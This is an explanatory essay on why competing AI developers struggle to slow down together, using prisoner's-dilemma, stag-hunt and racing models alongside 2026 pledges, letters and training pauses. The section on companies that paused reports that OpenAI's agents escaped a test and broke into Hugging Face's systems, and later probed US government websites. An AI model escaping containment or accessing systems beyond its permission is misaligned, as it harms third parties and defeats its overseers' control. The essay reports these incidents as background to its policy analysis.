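# Collective action between AI developers and the divide between catastrophic-risk and AI ethics researchers

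## Who needs to act together on AI, and what stands in the way?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete hard with one another. Several of their leaders say the whole industry should move more carefully, but each company finds it hard to hold back on its own. Researchers and campaigners outside the companies, and some inside them, also want more care. They might be able to restrain the companies together, but they often disagree about which harms matter most, and this makes it hard for them to join forces. Social scientists call these collective action problems.

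By late 2026, AI companies were visibly struggling to act together. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Amodei had made a similar appeal on 12 September, and Altman had agreed within hours. Eleven weeks after the September appeal, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan republished as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

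Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading AI startups could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. They say the obstacles are competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and a White House that does not want the United States to lose its edge over China.

### The parties

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. These companies' usual objection to slowing down is that a rival will take the lead, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic study of the contest between developers, starts from that objection. The company that builds a system can also be the one that learns what it can do and decides when to tell everyone else. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced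 that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group.

Catastrophic-risk researchers, often called the AI safety community, work mainly on preventing very large harms from AI, including the loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a typical institution in the field, publishes a newsletter for readers without technical training. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained a set of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies had just signed at the White House. Much of the field's work is more technical. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*,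 single out a research agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned philosophical worries into engineering questions. One of these, known as scalable oversight, is how people can supervise a system when they cannot check everything it does.

The AI ethics communities are the researchers and advocates who work mainly on fairness, accountability, labour, surveillance and power in AI systems that companies and governments have already built or deployed. A typical concern, mentioned at the start of Parthasarathy and Katzman's *Bringing Power In*, is the false arrest of people whom facial recognition software has wrongly matched to a suspect. Many academics in this field publish at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Organisations outside universities include the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit founded in 2018 to help citizens understand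 AI's effects on society and act on them. Its main publication, the *State of AI Ethics Report*, reached its seventh volume in November 2025.

The labels "catastrophic risk" and "AI ethics" describe lines of work better than groups of people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote about the dangers of competition between AI companies while all three worked at one, OpenAI, and their list of possible harms runs from biased credit decisions to the accidental escalation of wars. Robert de Neufville of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarized his own review of the subject for readers of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*). Roytburg and Miller studied 4,564 authors who had published at least two relevant papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025,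 and found that 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both fields. Since they sorted papers by keywords, the figure shows that the two fields share topics and terms, but it is weaker evidence of where researchers' loyalties lie.

### Collective action and free riding

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each has a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a community beside a lake, where each resident can throw garbage into the water or haul it to a less convenient landfill. One more can of garbage makes no noticeable difference, so each resident throws it in the lake. The lake becomes filthy, and every resident would have preferred making the trips to the landfill.

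A resident who dumps rubbish while the neighbours use the landfill is a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared good but leaves others to provide it. *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the reasoning. If the others contribute, I get the good anyway, and if they don't, my contribution won't produce it. Either way, I do better not to contribute. When everybody reasons this way, nobody contributes, so there is no shared good to free ride on.

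The size of a group affects how easily its members can act together. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people could hardly manage it. There are few frontier AI developers, so their situation is closer to that of the two neighbours. But AI companies keep much of their work secret, so they can't observe each other as easily as the neighbours could.

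Safety work in AI invites some free riding. A company that tests its models thoroughly pays the full cost of the testing, while any public confidence that results may benefit its careless rivals too. A careless rival may also gain a lead over the others, which the careless resident at the lake does not, so cooperation is harder than the lake example suggests.

When companies fail to cooperate, everyone else sometimes benefits. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which companies undercut each other even though they would all earn more by keeping prices high, and customers benefit. So the public has reason to be cautious when competitors ask to compete less. An agreement to fix prices would hurt the public, while an agreement to test dangerous systems properly might help it a great deal, and the companies could well describe both as responsible.

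Some joint tasks are easier because the parties' interests mostly align. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2021 review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, gives the example of establishing common platforms for AI. A common format for reporting accidents would be similar, since once most companies use it, none of them gains much by leaving. In a race, by contrast, a company may gain by exceeding the pace the others have agreed on. De Neufville and Baum treat both cases as collective action, while many philosophers reserve "collective action problem" for cases where interests conflict and call cases where they align coordination problems. Real cases can mix the two. For example, every developer might want a single industry-wide safety test, but each might prefer the test that its own models pass most easily.

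Two stories from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, help to distinguish temptation from mistrust. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences for possessing firearms. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent.

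In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Rushing keeps it from falling behind a rival that also rushes, and can win it the lead over a careful one. Even a perfectly trustworthy promise from the rival to take care would therefore not change its choice.

The second story is the stag hunt, also known as the assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag without a partner is worth nothing. A hunter who is sure the other will stay has no reason to leave, since 4 is more than 3. For a hunter who is unsure, waiting makes sense only if the chance that the other stays is better than three in four. Below that, a sensible hunter goes after the hare, even though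 both would have preferred to share the stag.

The remedy depends on whether developers face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it could be enough for each company to see that the others are keeping to the agreed pace. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to change the companies' incentives, for instance by fining one that rushes. Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt easier to solve. They add that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because a company that cheats today risks retaliation later. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they leave open how severe the collective action problem in AI will be.

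Neither outsiders nor rival companies can tell from the public appeals of 2026 alone whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each company would slow down if it were assured that the others would too, and the appeals sound like requests for that assurance. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would sound much the same. Each would also prefer general restraint to a general rush, and would do better still if its appeal persuaded the others to slow down while it carried on.

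### How the two problems connect

AI developers may face a race to the bottom on safety, in which one company cuts its safety spending to move faster and the others cut theirs to keep up. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from getting to market early, do not generally behave like this. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. A drug company can be careful without falling behind partly because its competitors have to be careful too.

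Industry self-regulation may work better when a government can enforce it. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme in the American chemicals industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. Two schemes in very different industries are weak evidence, but the comparison fits what one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma.

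According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. The companies later undertook to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). An external auditor is better than none, but rivals have reason to discount the result because the company being audited hires the auditor.

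*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that a key lever may lie within the companies, because governments are far removed from their work. This is partly right, since employees can put pressure on their companies from inside, as 1,386 of them did in a July 2026 statement on pacing the frontier that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists among its references. But employees cannot fine a competitor, and a company that lets them down is accountable to no one else unless outsiders are paying attention.

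Catastrophic-risk researchers and AI ethics communities are the obvious groups to hold AI developers to their promises. They can persuade legislators and the public that breaking a promise should have consequences, and they can examine what companies build and release. Roytburg and Miller describe a growing schism between the two communities, where one might expect people who care about preventing harm to collaborate extensively against the pull of the market. They cite broad support for the 2023 call for a research moratorium as one sign that the communities at least share a critique of unconstrained development.

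Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the split between catastrophic-risk and AI ethics researchers as a struggle over how to divide scarce resources, such as attention and funding, among competing concerns. They argue that when the two sides decline to engage with each other's work, it is harder to agree on what governments should do first. This can also weaken restraint on AI developers, because a legislator who hears different priorities from two sets of experts can use the disagreement as an excuse to act on neither, and a company can respond to whichever critics ask for less. This link is inferred from incentives, and nobody has measured how large the effect is.

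The critics' failure to work together is only partly a collective action problem. When both communities want the same thing, such as independent access to a company's systems, each may be tempted to free ride by spending its limited time on its own agenda and letting the other campaign. But better incentives will not bring them together on matters where their goals differ, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a forced synthesis could take away some of the two fields' useful independence.

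Agreements between companies are likely to cause friction between AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers. Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as a field that asks whose values and interests a system represents, and that looks for legal and institutional responsibility when it does harm. Someone with that training has good reason to distrust rules that companies write for themselves, and many in the field do. A catastrophic-risk researcher who fears that time is short may welcome the same rules as a start.

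Some people who want less regulation share a version of this suspicion. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply that small models also carry risks, especially when anyone can download and alter them. Developers who ask for rules are poorly placed to rebut Sacks's charge, whatever its merits. Support from critics with no stake in the companies would be more persuasive, but some of those critics distrust the rules for reasons similar to his.

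## Why would a developer that fears the risks not slow down alone?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help make it possible to slow their own industry down. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and a few days later the software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

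The signatories wrote that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for pacing that progress, but did not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause, only the option of one. They went to a government because, they said, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reprinted a comment by one signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, that it is in each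 company's interest to accelerate as hard as it can, even if humanity would do better if the future did not arrive all at once.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, which put the signatories at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Some of them had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. The letter is good evidence that many senior people in the industry feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence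 of how strong that pressure is, because people who set a fast pace have some reason to describe it as forced on them.

### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Most manufacturers make safe products without needing a pact with their rivals, because customers, courts and regulators make it expensive to sell unsafe ones. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Askell and colleagues point out that nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes. They accept that AI companies face the same incentives, but give several reasons to think these are weaker than in other industries.

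Customers can punish a developer for selling a dangerous product only if they can recognise the danger. Passengers cannot inspect the software that flies their plane, and buyers of complex AI models are in much the same position. The developer may not know how dangerous its model is either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company can therefore unintentionally spend too little on safety.

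The people harmed by an AI product are also often not its buyers. When a court uses a biased tool to predict who will reoffend, the bias harms the accused rather than the court that bought the tool. Lawsuits are the standard remedy for harm to third parties, but they can recover no more than the company's assets. Shareholders therefore lose the same amount whether a disaster causes just enough damage to bankrupt the developer or a hundred times more, so they have little financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster.

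Regulation could fill the gap, but regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another. Askell and colleagues add that if one system were suddenly years ahead of the rest, its owner might gain so much that customers and courts couldn't restrain the owner in time.

Competition makes each of these weaknesses matter more. A company certain to be first can spend an extra three months on testing and lose only that time. With a rival close behind, it may also lose first place. In the worst case, Askell and colleagues write, companies give up so much safety that winning is barely worth it even for the winner.

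The value of being first is uncertain. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn from the leader's mistakes in the market, and wait until the rules are clearer. Meta, for example, had fallen behind its rivals, but in October 2026 it released models that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said had reached the frontier. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who said Meta had caught up "like overnight". If a company can catch up that fast, losing the lead for a few months may do less damage than companies fear.

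### When taking care pays

Askell and colleagues express a developer's choice as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let p be the chance, as the developer sees it, that its rival will take care. Taking care makes sense when

p × (payoff if both take care) + (1 − p) × (payoff if only this developer does)

is greater than

p × (payoff if only this developer rushes) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both rush).

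Suppose two developers get 6 each if both take care and 2 each if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 0. These numbers are invented, but they form a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer thinks its rival will take care with probability p, taking care is worth 6p on average, and rushing is worth 8p + 2(1 − p), or 6p + 2. Rushing is better by 2 whatever p is, so a developer would rush even if it trusted its rival completely to take care.

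If the 8 is cut to 5, a developer gains less by rushing while its rival takes care, a factor Askell and colleagues call Low Advantage. Rushing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, and taking care is better once p is above 2/3. A smaller cut, to 7 or 6, would not make taking care better at any level of trust. OpenAI's example of Low Advantage is the USB connector. A manufacturer that departs from the standard gains nothing, because its plugs no longer fit.

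If the 2 also falls to 1, so that a general rush is worse for everyone, rushing is worth 4p + 1 and the developer needs only p above 1/2. This factor, called Shared Downside, helps because companies that dread a general rush have less to lose by trying to avoid one. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed operators that one plant's failure could hurt them all, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. AI companies could revise their estimate of the shared damage without an accident of that size if they came to believe the evidence that one is likely.

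The remaining payoffs work in the same way. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | Factor | Taking care pays when |
|---|---|---|
| None (6, 8, 0, 2) | | never |
| Rushing alone: 8 to 5 | Low Advantage | p is above 2/3 |
| Both rushing: 2 to 1 | Shared Downside | p is above 1/2 |
| Both taking care: 6 to 7 | Shared Upside | p is above 1/3 |
| Taking care alone: 0 to 1 | Low Exposure | p is above 0 |

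Low Exposure means that a careful company loses little if its rival cheats. When the European Union restricted lead in electronics, manufacturers that switched to lead-free solder didn't need to worry about a competitor that hadn't, because that competitor couldn't sell its products there. The fifth factor, High Trust, is p itself. A company can raise its rivals' p by showing them what it spends on safety.

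A regulator can change both payoffs from rushing by fining any developer that rushes, whether or not the other one does. Because rushing was better by exactly 2 in the original game, any fine above 2 makes taking care the better choice at every value of p, so the decision no longer depends on trust. But the regulator must be able to tell who is rushing, which is harder with AI than with solder.

Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies for moving real companies in this direction. The first is to correct false beliefs, including the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*: he hoped it would make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Second, companies could work together on shared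 safety problems, such as defences against the misuse of fake images and recordings. Third, they could open more of their work to outsiders, preferably in small steps so that no company risks much at any one step. Fourth, governments, customers or the industry itself could reward high standards, for example with early access to the newest computing hardware, and punish low ones.

This calculation doesn't establish what the payoffs in AI are. Askell and colleagues also admit that companies can be careful to different degrees, and that a company often can't tell whether its rival has kept an agreement. The calculation is still useful for judging proposals, because anyone who says a measure will get companies to cooperate ought to be able to say which payoff it changes and by how much.

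### How a close race makes the leader less careful

A table of four payoffs leaves out how far ahead the leader is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes this in a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team starts with a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system is safe, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster.

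A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can either accept defeat, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, or cut its own safety level to just under 0.4 and win, which is worth nearly 0.4. It will choose to win, so the leader has to set a lower level. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, and would gain nothing by it. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity.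 With an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe.

A founder who sincerely believes that every other company would misuse the technology has high enmity in this sense, even without malice, and will accept more danger to beat them.

Extra teams can also raise the risk. When more teams have capabilities spread over the same range, the top two tend to be closer together, which leaves the leader less room for safety precautions. Askell and colleagues likewise expect close rivals to make cooperation harder. By this reasoning, Meta's return to the frontier is bad news because it puts one more company close behind the leaders. The speed of Meta's return is also less reassuring, since companies that can overtake one another quickly are close rivals.

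The most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. Suppose two teams have a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages about 67 percent. Enmity is the same in both cases, but a leader that can see a rival just behind it knows that taking more precautions could lose it the race.

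This is compatible with the advice of Askell and colleagues that companies should be more open, because the effect of openness depends on what a company reveals. Evidence that a rival is taking care raises trust, while evidence that it is about to catch up raises competitive pressure. AI companies tend to publish test scores when they release a model, so their rivals know a good deal about their capabilities. Rivals have a much harder time seeing how carefully a company trained its model.

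Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume a single race with a finish line, where the winner takes everything. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be an endless contest to stay ahead, in which repeated dealings make cooperation easier. The percentages from the race model are therefore not forecasts. The link between a narrow lead and low safety is more believable, because it requires only a rival who could get ahead by being less careful.

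### Companies that did pause

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed by the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted by The Next Web. Most of the signatories don't run a company, but Amodei does, and several others are founders or chief scientists. Within weeks of the letter, two of the companies had stopped some of their work without waiting for the others to agree.

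OpenAI paused first. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

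According to the Associated Press, OpenAI went further in late September and paused the training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. The pause had no end date, and OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards.

It is hard to know how much revenue or competitive position the companies lost by pausing without figures from either of them. The pauses were partial. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that both companies were said to be working on new, more powerful models while they investigated what had gone wrong. A company that suspends one kind of training for two weeks can move its researchers and chips to other work.

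Even so, the pauses show that a company can sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so when their own systems had misbehaved and another incident would have exposed them to lawsuits, lost them customers and angered legislators. The incidents made rushing less worthwhile for each company, whatever its rivals did. A short pause also limits what rivals can gain.

If a developer slowed down alone because it feared a danger to the whole world, most of the benefit would go to others, and it would have to hold back for as long as the danger lasted, perhaps years. Investors make a long delay even more expensive. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly related to computing, and Forlini notes that it has to be able to justify the outlay. A developer might also doubt that its restraint would make anyone safer. Experts told Nolan that slowing down alone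 would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The economist Christian Catalini made the same point about countries when he asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves.

### The case that there is no problem to solve

Zuckerberg thinks Amodei and Altman have misdescribed the situation. On 15 September, three days after Amodei's appeal to the industry, Zuckerberg wrote that each company already has the means and the incentive to move at a safe speed. He argued that people won't want AI agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes him as writing, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," where alignment means getting a system to do what people intend.

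Zuckerberg offered Meta as proof that AI labs can regulate themselves. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). The delay does not seem to have ruined Meta's prospects, since its Muse assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store when it came out in September. This is evidence against the idea that a company must match its rivals' every step, but it would be stronger if outsiders knew how much of the delay was due to safety and how much to a product that wasn't ready.

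Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument at a Salesforce conference the same day. He said that companies should not release products they aren't confident in, and that the market would hold them to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Asianet Newsable quotes him as calling safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one". *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said no new laws were needed. He did not object to a company slowing itself down. Weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia would lose business in a general slowdown because it sells the chips that AI companies train their models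 on, but his argument still deserves an answer.

Zuckerberg and Huang are right about the harms that customers notice. An assistant that ignores instructions or leaks its owner's files will lose users, so a company has reason to prevent those harms without an agreement with its rivals. Their argument is weaker for harms to people who aren't customers. A model can do exactly what its user wants and still hurt somebody else, for example if the user is a criminal. Customers also can't reject a system that isn't for sale. One of the OpenAI models involved in the July break-in was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Liability does cover a case like that, but not a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

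Altman may agree with Zuckerberg more than his support for pacing suggests. At the same conference, according to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report, he said it was dangerous for a company to talk as if it would slow down only if its rivals did. If the report is accurate, he was rejecting the idea that a collective action problem excuses a company for doing something reckless because others would do it anyway. The problem explains why a company might behave that way, but it doesn't make the behaviour acceptable.

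Zuckerberg repeated his refusal in October. Forlini describes the result as a weakest-link problem, in which a slowdown is only as effective as its least willing member, so Meta alone could undo it. This is true if the danger comes from a particular capability and is the same whoever reaches it first. It is less true of accidents. Suppose that four companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18.5 percent. If three of them halve their risk by slowing down and the fourth carries on as before, the chance falls to about 12 percent. The three might still decide that this reduction isn't worth losing the lead for.

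In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could help to bring one about and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Askell and colleagues agree that hostile talk can be self-fulfilling, and worry that their own habit of treating companies as driven purely by profit could have the same effect.

This could happen with the payoffs of 6, 5, 0 and 1. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to take care will take care too. If a year of headlines about a deadly race lowers that estimate to 40 percent, the developer will rush, even though neither company's real interests have changed. Once the rival sees this, it has good reason to rush too. With the original payoffs, talk would make no difference, because a developer would rush whatever it believed about the others.

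*Pacing the Frontier* says that any company would lose too much by slowing down alone, which gives each company a reason to expect the others to keep going. Its signatures also show that more than a thousand people across rival companies, including some of their leaders, would like a way to slow down together.

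## When would competing developers slow down out of self-interest?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what competing firms would do without any enforcement if each pursued only its own profit.

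The payoff table above describes a single choice between care and haste, but developers choose their speed repeatedly and can react to their rivals. The same two economists, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University, included this in a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which they published in September. It gives the clearest account so far of when slowing down could be in a developer's own interest.

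### Two firms and a safety threshold

The model has two identical firms. At every moment, each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as it can go). A firm that pauses keeps the capability it has built and can restart at any time.

Safety research also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and its progress sets a threshold. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Economists call the rate of such a risk a hazard. A hazard of 0.2 a year means about an 18 percent chance of disaster within a year. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so the less capable firm adds no danger by catching up.

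Each unit of capability a firm adds raises its profit by α, and each unit its rival adds lowers it by a smaller amount, β. When the two advance side by side, each firm's profit grows by α − β per unit. Both firms discount future profit at a rate r. They are pacing when both move along the threshold at speed g, and racing when both move at speed 1.

The comparison is easiest when the hazard λ is the same however far past the threshold the leader has gone. A stream of profit that grows at a steady rate is worth 1 / (discount rate − growth rate) for each unit of profit today. Pacing from the threshold is therefore worth

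1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Racing makes profit grow faster, but the hazard reduces the value of later profit just as extra discounting would. Racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

If r is 0.3, α − β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, pacing is worth 5 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing is worth the same if the hazard is 0.1 a year, but only about 3.3 times current annual profit if the hazard is 0.2.

### Why both firms may race when both would rather pace

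At a hazard of 0.2, both firms would be better off if both paced, but they will do so only if pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives two cutoffs for the hazard that divide its possible values into three regions.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 in the example. Suppose the hazard is below this cutoff and both firms are at the threshold. If one firm goes at full speed, the other can't overtake it, so the first firm faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. Racing is worth more than pacing at this hazard, so a firm will break away and pacing can't last.

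The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. If a leader is at the threshold and its rival always races, staying there for a while means giving up profit growth at a rate of (1 − g)α but avoiding the hazard λ. When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by waiting even though its rival is catching up, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Racing can continue there because one firm can't make the world safer by slowing down alone. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the most capable system advances as fast as before, and the firm that slowed down loses profit without reducing the risk.

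The table adds the assumption that α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, which puts the upper cutoff at 0.25.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5 | 6.7 | racing |
| 0.12 | 11% | 5 | 4.5 | pacing or racing |
| 0.20 | 18% | 5 | 3.3 | pacing or racing |
| 0.30 | 26% | 5 | 2.5 | pacing |

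The middle region is a stag hunt, because each firm would pace if it could count on the other to do the same. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm is harmed by its rival's progress. At the lowest hazard, the firms have no collective action problem with each other, since both do better by racing. Their racing may still be a serious problem for everyone else, because ten years of it at a hazard of 0.05 carries a 39 percent chance of disaster.

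Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.1. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience helps when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in a race. With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

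The incentive to slow down also depends on where firms start. Firms already past the threshold would have to pause until safety research caught up, and the danger would continue during the pause. At a hazard of 0.2, the formulas imply that a joint pause is worth more than a race only if safety research can catch up within about 1.6 years. Firms that delay pacing too long may therefore lose their incentive to do it.

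In the middle region, each firm can also keep the other pacing by pacing as long as the other does and threatening to race forever if it stops. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium, but carrying it out would expose everyone to the disaster the firms were trying to avoid.

### What hidden progress does to pacing

AI companies usually use their newest models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this as a fixed delay before a firm's new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival still believes that both are pacing.

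In the example, a firm that secretly races for a year gets half a unit ahead. Once its rival finds out, both firms race at full speed, so the gap never closes. The lead makes the cheater's profit about 16 percent higher than it would be if the rival had kept up. The model's formula implies that at a hazard of 0.2, firms can sustain pacing if each detects cheating within about 4.6 years, but at 0.12, not far above the lower cutoff, they must detect it within about eight months. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain pacing however long detection takes.

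Hidden progress can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would do best by breaking away in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance to an evaluator working inside the company.

Seeing a rival's actions sooner does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the delay tends to be very long, the firms may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. If there is no delay, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and follow.

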